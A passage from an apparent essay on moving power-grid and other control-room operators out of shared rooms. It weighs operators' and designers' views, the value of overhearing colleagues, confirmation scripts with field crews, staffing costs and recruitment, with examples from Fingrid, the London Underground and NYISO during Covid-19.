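The workshops with Fingrid's grid operators in Finland were about future control rooms, so the operators could have proposed something radical. They asked for better overviews, easier access to past events and mobile tools for sharing information with field crews. They also liked having the state of the telephone system on a large shared display, because it helped them coordinate calls.

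In a separate workshop, 18 people, 16 of them from the design department of the automation company Metso, invented future control rooms. Many imagined operators working in different places and solving problems through instant messages and online communities. The two workshops set different tasks, so they do not prove that operators and designers want different things. But a company that consulted only the designers would have heard little about the shared room.

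The survey of 155 control room operators does not fill the gap either, because all of its scenarios involved assistants for people who still worked in a control room. The operators preferred systems that preserved their autonomy, but this could support opposite predictions about a portable console, which might give them more freedom to move or make them feel that they were never off duty.

A direct question would have to specify the change. If asked "Would you accept working without a control room?", one operator might imagine a better office in another city and another might imagine losing their job. Asking operators both before and after they tried the new arrangement would also help, because opinions of an imagined workplace are a poor guide to what people will think once they work there.

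### Colleagues, costs and hazards

People who share a control room can act on what they overhear without being asked. Christian Heath and Paul Luff described this in 1991 after studying a control room on the London Underground. The person responsible for passenger announcements overheard the controller's calls to drivers and began preparing an announcement before anyone requested it. Controllers sometimes spoke aloud so that colleagues could follow their work. A message sent to a particular person does not have this effect, because the sender has to know in advance who needs it.

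Grid operators use each other in a similar way. According to Svensson and colleagues, TSO operators often analyse incoming data individually and hold a short meeting when they reach different conclusions. Some interviewees hoped that decision-support tools would remove these differences. That would save time, but a disagreement can be the first sign that someone has misread the situation, and if everyone trusts the same tool, they could all make the same mistake. A Nordic grid operator who answered Svensson's questionnaire thought the layout of the control centre mattered most during a disturbance, when communication is crucial.

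Other checks do not require people to share a room. *Habits Over Routines* (Silvast, Virtanen and Abram, 2022) studied two electricity distribution control rooms in the north of England through interviews with 12 operators and about 20 hours of observation. When a field engineer telephoned, the operator repeated each detail back until both were certain which piece of equipment they meant. A mistake could electrocute someone, so the company gave both sides a script rather than relying on good habits. The script works because both people know they cannot see each other.

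A company that spreads its operators out can replace some of what they lose. It can write a procedure for confirming instructions and keep a voice channel open so that people can overhear one another. It is harder to write a procedure for noticing that a colleague has gone quiet. Judging by what the head of the fire and rescue centre said, people often miss this even in a shared room, so companies should not assume that people who sit together look after each other.

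The savings depend heavily on how many operators a centre needs. Staffing one position around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or between five and six people who each work 1,600 hours. Five sites with one position each therefore need about 27 people. Moving all five positions to one centre saves on buildings and makes it easier to cover for illness, but if every site keeps its own operator, the number of people hardly changes. If three operators on duty at a time can look after all five sites, it falls to about 16. Most of the saving in wages comes from having operators look after more than one site at once, a practice that IFATCA opposes at airports and that also worries people when it is applied to ships and reactors.

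Recruitment could also improve because a centre in a city is easier to staff than an isolated plant. The English company that Silvast and colleagues studied had traditionally hired control engineers for their field experience, but had begun to look for computing skills and even regarded skill at computer games as a good sign. Such recruits may adapt quickly to a remote centre, but they will also know the least about the equipment and have the most need to visit the site and spend time with the crews who repair it.

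Safety alone may justify moving an offshore platform's operators to land, because they avoid both the helicopter flight and the risk of fire. Operators at an isolated mine or reactor would gain something similar. A grid company already has these benefits, since its operators work far from the high-voltage equipment and one room covers a whole region. Sending them home would save little more than the room, and they would lose the colleagues they consult when something unusual happens.

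In the spring of 2020, grid companies had to decide whether to keep operators in their control rooms. To protect its operators from Covid-19, NYISO, which runs New York State's grid, housed a group of them at its control centres for weeks while most of its other employees worked from home. A secure portable console could still help a grid company if a fire or flood disabled the control room, but it would have to work, and operators would need to have practised using it.
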